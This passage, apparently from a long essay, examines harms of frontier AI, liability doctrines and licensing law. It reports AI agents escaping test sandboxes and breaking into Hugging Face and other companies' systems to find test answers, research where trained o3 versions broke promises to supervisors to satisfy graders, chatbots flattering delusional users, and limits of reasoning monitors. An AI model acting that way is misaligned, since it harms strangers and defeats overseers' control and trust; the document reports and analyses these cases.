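| A user gets help with a weapon | No | In part | Large | The public, by the user's act |
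| A chatbot deepens a user's delusion | Yes, for a small share of users | Probably most of it | Very large | The user, through a long exchange that neither side planned |
| An agent breaks into a system unasked | Yes, if a difficult task counts as ordinary use | Much of it; how much is in dispute | Very large | Strangers, by no person's deliberate act |

Helping someone make a weapon looks most like pathogen research. Most people who ask how a virus spreads are students, doctors or worried parents, and a model that refused them all would lose much of its value. Refusing only the most detailed requests preserves more of that value. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so checks on orders for synthetic DNA would help whether or not AI was involved. This harm is incidental, and the comparison with a tool fits it fairly well.

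The delusion case is harder. Suppose a man becomes convinced that he has found a secret law of physics and talks about it every night to a chatbot that keeps agreeing. He is using the product as sold and has no bad intentions. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people, although the estimate does not measure whether the chatbot made any of them worse.

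Some of this harm comes from design choices that a company can reverse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it flattered users too much, and partly blamed the weight training gave to users' thumbs-up ratings. The benefit of a sympathetic chatbot doesn't depend on flattery either. In a trial at Dartmouth College, people with depression used a chatbot built for therapy while staff watched for danger. They reported that their symptoms fell by about half on average, a larger improvement than in a group still waiting for access. This harm therefore probably fits best in the legal category of design defects. But if agreeable answers keep people subscribing, the company has a milder version of the cigarette maker's problem, because removing the harmful feature could lose it customers.

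Suppose a customer gives an AI agent a difficult programming task, and it breaks into a stranger's server because the answer might be there. Pitt's slogan that people do the killing doesn't help here, because the agent would have done the same for a more honest customer. Whether the harm is intrinsic depends on what "works as designed" means for a system that nobody designed in detail. Engineers draw every part of a saw, whereas OpenAI's engineers designed a training process that produced the agents' behaviour. If "designed" means what the company intended, the break-in was a malfunction, and so incidental. But if this kind of training regularly produces agents that break rules to finish their work, the danger is in every copy, like the generic risks that Page distinguished from manufacturing flaws.

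The disagreement between people who call AI a tool and those who want a ban is therefore largely empirical. They disagree about how much harm occurs when the model works properly and nobody misuses it, and whether safeguards can remove that harm without removing what people pay for.

### Evidence on unintended behaviour

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research, looked for one possible source of such harm. A model trained by reinforcement learning might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to do whatever its grader rewards. Both lead to the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other, the two preferences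 were swapped. The researchers then gave both copies a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task.

The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its training. With the early version, the copy whose grader supposedly rewarded finishing broke its promise 40% of the time and the other copy 24%, a gap of 16 percentage points. With the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points. More training made the model's honesty depend more on what its grader seemed to reward, although nobody had trained it to be dishonest. Tests of coding style showed a related trend, which was stronger in some tests than in others.

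These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the results don't show how the released model behaved. But the researchers doubt that ordinary safety training would solve the problem, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward scores as well as one that shares its developer's aims, so training doesn't penalise it.

Other evidence suggests that the effect is not general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training was probably much lighter than o3's, so both findings may be right, but one company's model is weak evidence for a claim about all models.

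*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology to try to explain why training spreads habits that nobody chose to reward. In one training step, the change in a trait's frequency equals the covariance between having the trait and being reinforced. Suppose a model looks through files it was not given in 20% of its attempts at a task. Those attempts succeed a little more often, so one training step makes them 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.95 times as likely, which raises their share to 24%. If the same advantage persisted for ten steps, the share would reach about 72%, even though the grader never checked which files the model opened.

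Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a way to measure which pressures in training make a trait spread, and tests it on several kinds of training. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* suggested the same. The intuition is that a model trained on one kind of task needs only a habit suited to that task, while a model trained on a thousand kinds benefits from working out what the grader wants. However, doing what the user asks also works across many tasks. Which of the two strategies becomes more common presumably depends on how often graders reward the wrong thing, and developers can influence that.

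The July incident is the best evidence from outside an experiment. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into other companies' systems, mainly to look for answers to the test. OpenAI describes these as "dangerous actions that no human directed". Agents that should have worked alone shared what they found. Of the agents that recognised the break-in was wrong, some declined to take part and others carried on.

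The breach was not entirely isolated. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the day before OpenAI acknowledged its part in the breach, it described pausing another unreleased model that had escaped from its test environment and posted to a public website. Porcaro mentions that a model tested by Britain's AI Security Institute tried to break into the institute's systems, also to get answers to an impossible test.

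These cases look more like a correctable fault because the agents broke the rules mostly when honest work was failing. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's test, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI is now changing its training to reward a model for stopping or asking for help when a task looks broken. If that works, users lose little. But an agent can't always tell an impossible task from one that nobody has solved yet, and customers will pay a great deal for solutions to the second kind.

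### What safeguards remove

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks the systems around it. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. Neither this monitoring nor the ChatGPT instructions and software were in use during the incident.

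This is strong evidence that much of the danger can be separated from the benefit, since ChatGPT remains useful with the safeguards on. But the evidence comes from the company responsible, and its staff already knew about the incident when they improved their monitoring methods. Højmark and colleagues also warn that a model can act on what it has learned about its grader without mentioning it in writing, so reading the model's reasoning is not enough to detect this.

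Even after a hundredfold reduction, the number of incidents also depends on how often agents are used. If an unprotected agent misbehaved once in 100 difficult tasks and a protected one once in 10,000, a company that ran a million of these tasks with protected agents would still have about 100 incidents. Many would be harmless, but most carmakers would not accept brakes that failed at that rate.

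These safeguards work only while someone keeps them on. OpenAI had deliberately reduced them to test what its models could do, and it expects other models, including open ones that anyone can modify, to reach similar abilities soon. Axios reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, still responded to the breach by calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". OpenAI also argued that such models can find weaknesses before attackers do. Attackers and defenders can use the same ability to find flaws, just as they can use the same encryption, so safeguards can limit what an agent does unasked more easily than what its user asks for.

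### A catastrophe that has not happened

Epidemiologists established tobacco's harm by comparing deaths among smokers and non-smokers. They found the same result in country after country, and can now say roughly how many smokers will die from smoking. Nobody can make such a count for superintelligence now, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that it would kill everyone, nobody could make one afterwards either.

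Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and more research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further observations settled whether the asteroid was on course to hit. They contrast this with nuclear war, which is known to be possible and whose probability further observation won't settle. They also distrust numerical estimates of AI risk, because there is no set of similar past events to base them on.

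A speculative harm can still be intrinsic. Cigarettes caused cancer in ordinary use in 1930, when hardly anyone had measured it. The lack of statistics affects only how confident anyone should be that the harm exists. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about present methods, the catastrophe would come from a system doing what its training had made it do, with no user at fault, so it would be as intrinsic as lung cancer is to smoking. If they are wrong, there may be no such harm to classify. Their hypothesis is supported by an argument and some smaller failures, whereas the link between smoking and cancer is supported by observed death rates.

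How much the smaller failures support it is debatable. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that a badly behaved system would fail in less important settings first, and that its owners would then shut it down and redesign it. That partly happened in July. OpenAI quarantined the model and delayed its largest training runs. But the agents had already broken into other companies' systems, and OpenAI took about a week to learn that its own models were responsible. The agents were looking for test answers, not for power over people. The incident shows that a capable system can do serious things nobody asked for, which some critics had doubted, but not that a more capable one would aim to kill anyone.

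## Liability for harm done by frontier AI

People have begun to sue over frontier AI before anyone has settled which category it belongs in. Ramakrishnan (2026) observes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only kind of liability that clearly applies to American AI developers today. To hold a developer liable on any other basis, a victim has to persuade a court or a legislature that a model is a product, or that developing one is an abnormally dangerous activity.

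### The first suits

Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind it and Google. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal trial judge let most of the case go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of a proper check on users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. That distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, because it does harm through what it says. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, because the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle the case along with four others.

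Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their sixteen-year-old son killed himself. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. They also allege that OpenAI launched the model he used early, to beat Google by one day, that it squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week, and that Sam Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI answered in November that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health, and that Adam had been ill before he used it. Both sides were arguing about care and causation, and their arguments didn't depend on whether ChatGPT is a product.

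Many similar suits have followed. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents several families, announced three more that accuse OpenAI of negligence, one over the death of a fifteen-year-old. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described the fights over AI that month as in discovery, when each side must hand over documents, and headed toward juries.

In other cases the user hurt somebody else. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that a woman alleges ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. This resembles the argument that protected American gun makers from Mexico's lawsuit, but it is weaker here because OpenAI's computers handled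 every message between the gunman and ChatGPT, while a gun maker never hears from the person who fires the gun.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the states filed separately but share lawyers, and that their complaints contain long identical passages. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) connects the suits to Meta's earlier $18 billion settlement over children's safety. *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the states also object to what they call "cyberhacking agents". OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

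The eight suits are less than two months old. Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying it’s hurting kids* (2026) reports that they rest on consumer protection laws. The states can therefore focus on what OpenAI told the public and largely avoid the question of whether a chatbot is a product. A similar approach worked against the tobacco companies, and it has the same limit, because a company that was honest about a harmful chatbot would have a good defence.

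### What each label changes

| If the law treats the case as | The victim must show | Harm done through a malicious user | Harm done by an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Too little care, which caused the injury | Sometimes covered | Covered |
| A defective product | A defect, which caused the injury | Covered if a missing safeguard counts as a defect | Probably not covered, since nobody sold the model |
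| An abnormally dangerous activity | That the activity caused the injury | In dispute | Covered |
| Deceptive selling | A misleading claim to consumers | Rarely covered | Not covered |

Ramakrishnan thinks product liability law leaves large gaps, because it applies only to things a company sells or distributes. It would not cover killings by a thief who used a model stolen from a badly guarded server, or harm from a model the developer uses only internally.

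OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face falls into the second gap, and negligence law may not help much either. American courts seldom make a careless person pay for purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that repeatedly enters a stranger's database without damaging anything, leaving the owner to spend a lot of money working out what happened. Under present law the owner would probably recover nothing. He calls such cases "remedial black holes" and proposes a new duty on developers to take care not to release agents that commit acts that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person committed them.

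### Bills and a directive

Legislatures can settle questions about AI liability that courts have left open. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers in federal court on principles taken from product liability. It lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it. California has taken a smaller step. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code stops a defendant from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

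In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, published two model bills for state legislatures, each of which uses a different label. One, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would make a frontier model a product and its developer the manufacturer, even if customers only reach the model over the internet. A developer could avoid liability by proving that somebody else had altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning, meaning extra training for a particular job, would not count as such an alteration.

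A court deciding whether a model is defective would consider whether a person could realistically have understood and stopped what it was doing, how well the developer guarded it, and how thoroughly the developer tested it before release. Most of these factors concern the developer's behaviour, so the bill's standard is closer to negligence than its title suggests. However, a developer could not escape liability merely by showing that it had followed usual industry practice.

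The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would declare the development, training and release of a frontier model abnormally dangerous. Developers would then be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which the bill defines as any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths;
- serious injury or illness in at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
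- more than $1 billion in property damage within twelve months.

Under the bill, a company that publishes a model for anyone to download would remain liable for five years for any catastrophe it could reasonably have foreseen. Businesses that only use or resell a model would be exempt, though other laws could still apply to them.

These thresholds keep ordinary disputes out of the bill, but they work oddly for widely used models because the bill adds up the deaths that a developer's models cause over twelve months. A chatbot that answers hundreds of millions of medical questions might contribute to 100 deaths in a year through ordinary mistakes while preventing thousands. Its developer would then be strictly liable for a catastrophe.

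The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court must presume a defect if the victim shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. The directive covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost private data. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. A developer can usually also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on sale. This defence may matter a good deal for frontier AI, because its developers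 understand it so poorly.

### The case for strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil compares frontier developers to people who blast rock or keep tigers, who are strictly liable for the injuries they cause. He thinks companies that train the most capable models should be strictly liable too. According to Ramakrishnan, Renee Henson also supports strict liability, in her case for catastrophic harms. Porcaro wants it for break-ins by AI agents.

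Weil thinks negligence is inadequate for two main reasons. First, some dangerous behaviour emerges in training in ways that nobody can yet predict or prevent, and a court cannot find a company negligent for omitting a precaution that does not exist. Second, causation is difficult to prove. A victim who shows that a developer did too little testing must still show that more testing would have prevented the injury, and nobody can establish that by examining the model's internal workings.

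Section 520 and the later Restatement suggest that courts would first have to accept that the activity is uncommon. A critic wrote that even Weil thinks frontier AI is very unlikely to fit the legal definition. Weil replied that training and deploying frontier models is clearly uncommon because it takes enormous computing resources. He expects the argument to be about whether a highly significant risk remains after reasonable care. Ramakrishnan answers that dangerous abilities will spread to many more developers, and that courts have generally refused to hold the seller of a dangerous thing strictly liable for what buyers do with it.

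Others think it is too early for any kind of liability to do much. Kevin Frazier supported a ten-year federal ban on state AI rules, arguing that differing state rules would burden small developers and that nobody yet knows what good practice in AI looks like. Weil (2025) replied in *The Case for AI Liability* that the ban would remove existing accountability and put nothing in its place.

### The case for negligence

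Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model does while most of the good goes to other people. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about safe doses of common medicines. In a year, the answers spare users $50 million in harm and earn the developer $5 million. A few people misuse the information and cause $10 million in harm that no reasonable safeguard would have prevented. The public is $40 million better off, but under strict liability the developer loses $5 million and would do better to make the chatbot refuse such questions. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing for a reasonable decision, so it lets the chatbot keep answering.

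The problem is worse for general-purpose models than for self-driving cars, because a developer cannot foresee or insure against everything people might do with a general-purpose model. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. Hardly anyone would want the developer to pay for the theft.

Weil answers that governments should reward the benefits separately, with grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan replies that a general grant would not solve the problem, because the developer could take the money and still refuse to discuss doses. He argues that the only thing that would help is a subsidy for particular kinds of answer, which would be very hard to administer, and he seems to be right.

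A supporter of strict liability could limit it to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen. Ramakrishnan thinks judges would struggle to decide which abilities qualify. The danger increases by degrees from a model that finds flaws in simple programs, to one that finds flaws in complicated programs, to one that can attack a power grid on its own. A judge who has to weigh the risk of each ability against its uses is already doing most of what negligence law requires. The Future of Life Institute's bill avoids this difficulty by drawing the line according to the size of the harm.

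Ramakrishnan argues that releasing a model can itself be negligent, even if no precaution would have prevented the harm. In an English case about a cricket ball that hit a passer-by, Lord Reid said that if people cannot play on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Pennsylvania's highest court has likewise held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had argued in its defence that its model's behaviour was impossible to prevent. A company that did so might expose itself to punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish a defendant.

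This is convincing for a chatbot that urges a child to die. It is less convincing when several companies have released similar models, because a jury would then have to condemn the whole industry's practice, and courts were very reluctant to let juries do that with cigarettes. Ramakrishnan points out that judges often relax the rules of proof when the carelessness is clear. In 1998, a federal appeals court held that if an act was careless because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happened, a jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it.

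### When a model malfunctions

Ramakrishnan accepts that some victims should not have to prove carelessness in detail. Suppose a psychotic man tells a chatbot that his mother is plotting to kill him, the chatbot agrees, and he kills her. A lawsuit against OpenAI makes similar allegations. The mother's family would probably find evidence of carelessness eventually, but the search would be expensive, and many of the experts who could help have worked for AI companies or depend on those companies for access.

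He proposes that judges let such a case go to the jury on the evidence of the model's behaviour alone. Judges already do this in negligence cases when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window, because barrels rarely do that unless somebody was careless. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it was careful. Either way, a careful developer could still win, which is the main difference from strict liability.

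The difficult part is defining a malfunction. Ramakrishnan offers several possible definitions. A model might malfunction when it does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, when it violates a clear expectation of safety, or when it does something its developer meant it not to do.

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, has identified a problem with relying on the developer's intentions. An engineer designs an airbag to open under certain physical conditions, so an airbag that follows the design has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger gets hurt. But AI developers state their safety aims as results, such as "do not crash". Every crash then departs from what the developer intended, and under the current Restatement that could make the developer strictly liable however careful it was, leaving it worse off than a developer that set no such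 aim. Geistfeld would return to what he takes to be the original meaning of the 1965 Restatement and ask whether the system performed more dangerously than adequately warned consumers would expect.

His approach removes the penalty for trying, but consumers' expectations are a poor guide when the victim is a stranger. In 1998 a federal appeals court dismissed a claim against a company whose fertiliser had been made into a bomb, because the victims could not show that it was less safe than a farmer would expect. The victims' own expectations were not considered. Warnings could also protect companies too much. Comment i protected cigarette makers because smokers knew the danger, and an on-screen warning that a chatbot makes mistakes might similarly protect AI companies, unless courts were strict about what counts as adequate. Ramakrishnan's test, which asks whether a person who did what the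 AI did would have committed a crime, is the best of these for strangers, since it depends on neither the developer's aims nor the customer's expectations. It is less useful for a wrong diagnosis, because a doctor who makes one does not commit a crime.

### Harm too large to pay for

All of these rules depend on the company being able to pay. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss is $10 billion, so it would be worth spending up to that much to remove the risk. But a company worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. Even under strict liability, it has no financial reason to spend more than $1 billion on safety. If the possible harm were $5 trillion, its expected payment would still be $1 billion.

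Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives such a company a better incentive. Suppose an $800 million safeguard, worth $5 billion to the public, would halve the risk, and a court would accept it as reasonable care. Under strict liability, the safeguard lowers the company's expected payment from $1 billion to $500 million, so it costs more than it saves. Under negligence, it removes the payment, so the company should buy it. However, this works only if the company expects a jury to find that it took reasonable care, and after a trillion-dollar disaster jurors may be unwilling to find that of any company. Under either rule, the company would have no financial reason to buy a safeguard that cost $2 billion.

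Liability can even increase the danger after a first disaster. A company that expects lawsuits to bankrupt it has little left to lose, so it may take larger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan worries that a developer in this position would race faster towards more powerful AI.

Compulsory insurance would make a developer pay for some of the risk in advance, while it still had money, and insurers could charge careful companies less. But it would cover only a small part of a catastrophe. Private insurers will sell an American nuclear site $500 million of cover, which is one two-thousandth of the harm in the example. A shared fund like the one under the Price-Anderson Act would add something, though few companies could contribute. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill does not require developers to carry any insurance, so the right to compensation it gives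 victims might be worth very little.

To address insolvency, Weil proposes changing the law so that people can sue over disasters that are "nearly catastrophic" (AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, 2024). Suppose the model in the example also has a 20% chance of causing a smaller accident that shows how a catastrophe could happen. If a court added $50 billion in punitive damages to the compensation for such an accident, a developer worth $100 billion could pay them, and its expected cost would rise by $10 billion, the full expected harm of the catastrophe.

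This ingenious method is the only form of liability discussed here that would charge a company for a catastrophe it could never pay for. But a court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened. The Supreme Court also held in 2003 that punitive damages much more than nine times the compensation will seldom be constitutional. If the smaller accident did $10 million in harm, the limit would be around $90 million, far below $50 billion. The method also fails if no smaller accident comes before the catastrophe, or if the company hides the ones that do.

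Rules that apply before harm happens do not depend on what a company can pay afterwards. In a 2024 newspaper article, Ramakrishnan called tort law the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared. He now says they are appearing, and wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, with independent experts or officials checking that they do. Liability would still be useful alongside such rules, because regulators miss things and companies can win them over.

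### The candour problem

A court can hold a company negligent only for a risk it could have foreseen, and a company that knew of a danger and went ahead may also owe punitive damages. AI companies have supplied an unusual amount of evidence that they could foresee the risks and knew of them. Their chief executives warn in public that the technology may be catastrophic, and their researchers publish tests in which models deceive people. VandeHei and Allen write that "candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation", and they expect company lawyers to push for less candor.

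The Raine case shows that safety work can help either side in court. The parents rely on objections from OpenAI's own safety staff, while OpenAI relies on its test results as proof of care. VandeHei and Allen mention the argument that AI companies may escape the worst liability because they often spoke about the dangers and took pains to reduce them. That should help a company that acted on its warnings, but a company that warned of a danger and then released the model unchanged would have a weaker defense than if it had said nothing.

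Liability can also discourage companies from learning about harm. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of who used it and how. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, there may be no records, and the victim of a cyberattack will find it hard to prove which model the attacker used. This makes the developer harder to hold liable, even though publishing the model is the riskier form of release. A company that reads its users' conversations closely will also find it harder to claim that it could not have known about a gunman.

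Under strict liability, the victim would no longer need to prove what the company knew, but Ramakrishnan thinks this would solve only part of the problem. Evidence of what the company knew would still lead to punitive damages and larger awards from angry juries. Evidence that the model caused the harm would become more damaging to the company, because it might be all the victim needed.

Legislatures could instead penalize developers for failing to investigate the harm their models might do. The Future of Life Institute's product bill would require developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If the records were missing, a court could assume that they would have hurt the developer's case. If a developer never tested its model, there would be no results to keep, but the court would have to consider the lack of testing when deciding whether the model was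 defective. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a developer that failed to discover and disclose a harm, or that did not employ independent investigators.

Another possibility is to limit the use of a developer's safety research as evidence against it. American courts generally do not let a victim use repairs made after an accident as proof of carelessness, because that might discourage owners from making them. A similar rule for safety research would encourage companies to do more of it, but such a rule might have kept the tobacco companies' internal documents from the smokers who sued them. Protecting only what a developer promptly reports to a regulator would be safer, because a company that concealed its findings would lose the protection. It would also require a regulator with the staff and legal power to read the reports and act on them.

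## Licensing and classification of frontier AI in law

A court can judge a product after seeing what it has done, but legislators writing rules that apply before any harm happens have to define the dangerous models in advance. They have found this hard, and have tried classifying AI by its uses, its capabilities, and the computing power used to train it.

### The "dual-use foundation model"

President Biden made the first American attempt to classify frontier AI in law with an executive order of 30 October 2023, which introduced the term "dual-use foundation model". The term covered models that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), were trained on broad data and suited many purposes. They also had to be good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to become good at them. The order's examples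 were helping an amateur build a biological or nuclear weapon, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

A model met this definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. The order therefore classified models by hazard rather than by risk. That makes sense because a thief can copy a model file and remove its safeguards, but it also meant that developers could not take a model out of the category, however careful they were.

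Nobody had a reliable test for these abilities, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. A developer had to report to the government if it used more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train a model, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The reports covered training plans, protection against theft and the results of safety tests. Developers did not need permission to train or release a model. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished writing a permanent reporting rule. California's law and a bill in Congress kept the 10²⁶ threshold.

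### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, began as a law regulating how AI is used. The 2021 draft banned a few uses, imposed strict duties on some others and left the rest nearly unregulated.

The EU AI Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025. They cover, for example, scoring citizens on their social behaviour, reading employees' emotions at work, and collecting photographs from the internet to build facial recognition databases. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

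The EU's "high-risk" uses of AI include choosing between job applicants, marking exams, and deciding who gets credit. A company that sells a system for one of these uses must manage its risks, keep records, make human oversight possible, and check before sale that the system complies. It can usually do this check itself. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

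ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022, did not fit this scheme because it was not built for a particular use. Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models, with heavier duties for those that pose "systemic risk", meaning models that are at least as capable as the most advanced ones and could do large-scale damage. The law presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

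The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines for breaking them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can order a model off the market, but a developer does not need its approval before releasing one, so the system is closer to registration than to licensing.

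The Act now classifies AI by both use and capability, and the two methods can give different results. A small model that ranks job applicants is high-risk even though it could not help anybody attack a power grid. A frontier model that could help with such an attack is not high-risk when people use it to plan holidays, but it probably poses systemic risk. Each method covers harms that the other misses. An inspector can examine whether a ranking of applicants is unfair only once somebody has chosen the use, because fairness depends on the job and the people applying. Classifying by capability covers harms such as help with a nerve agent, which is dangerous whatever use the developer intended.

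### California

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and release a report on each new frontier model. An incident counts as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A developer must report a serious safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

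SB 53 doesn't set a standard for the model. A company that published a weak plan and followed it would comply, and the law gives no official the power to stop a release. It most resembles the law on selling shares, which lets a company offer a bad investment as long as it describes the investment honestly. But some of SB 53's provisions apply before release. Large developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

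In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal law called the Great American AI Act. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), it could have overridden three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it was worse than nothing as written because it would override the states. OpenAI made a similar proposal that month, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes as writing the laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then barring the states from adding their own.

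### Four bills in Congress

By December the main federal bills no longer included provisions to override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for the evaluation of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further.

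| Bill | What triggers coverage | Who tests | Standard | Who may block | Older regime it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | A frontier model, before internal use or release | Government staff inside the company | Safety standards set by the government | Commerce Secretary | Resident inspectors at nuclear plants |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Independent verifiers | Official approval | Commerce Department regulator | Approval of medicines |
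| FRONTIER Act | In the July text, 10²⁶ operations and company size | Independent verifiers | No binding federal standard in the revised bill | Commerce Department regulator | Audits of company accounts |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Any "advanced" AI, as a new department defines it | The department | Rules still to be written; no superintelligence at all | The department | Nuclear weapons law, with permits for everything below the ban |

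Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the SAFE draft on 2 December. Because Maloy is a Republican, it is the only one of the newer bills with support from both parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the draft "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. The draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders, which would give a company in Hugging Face's position a claim it probably lacks today.

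The most unusual part of SAFE would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, require a company to set and keep limits on how fast its models' abilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it forbid AI research that runs without people. Licensing bodies rarely control how fast an industry improves. The nearest precedent may be the Drug Enforcement Administration's annual production quotas for the most tightly controlled drugs, but those limit how much of a known substance is made, while CAISI would be limiting something that nobody has made yet.

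Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR bill is the clearest example of licensing, because a developer would need approval for each advanced model before releasing it. FRONTIER is the least demanding of the three bills.

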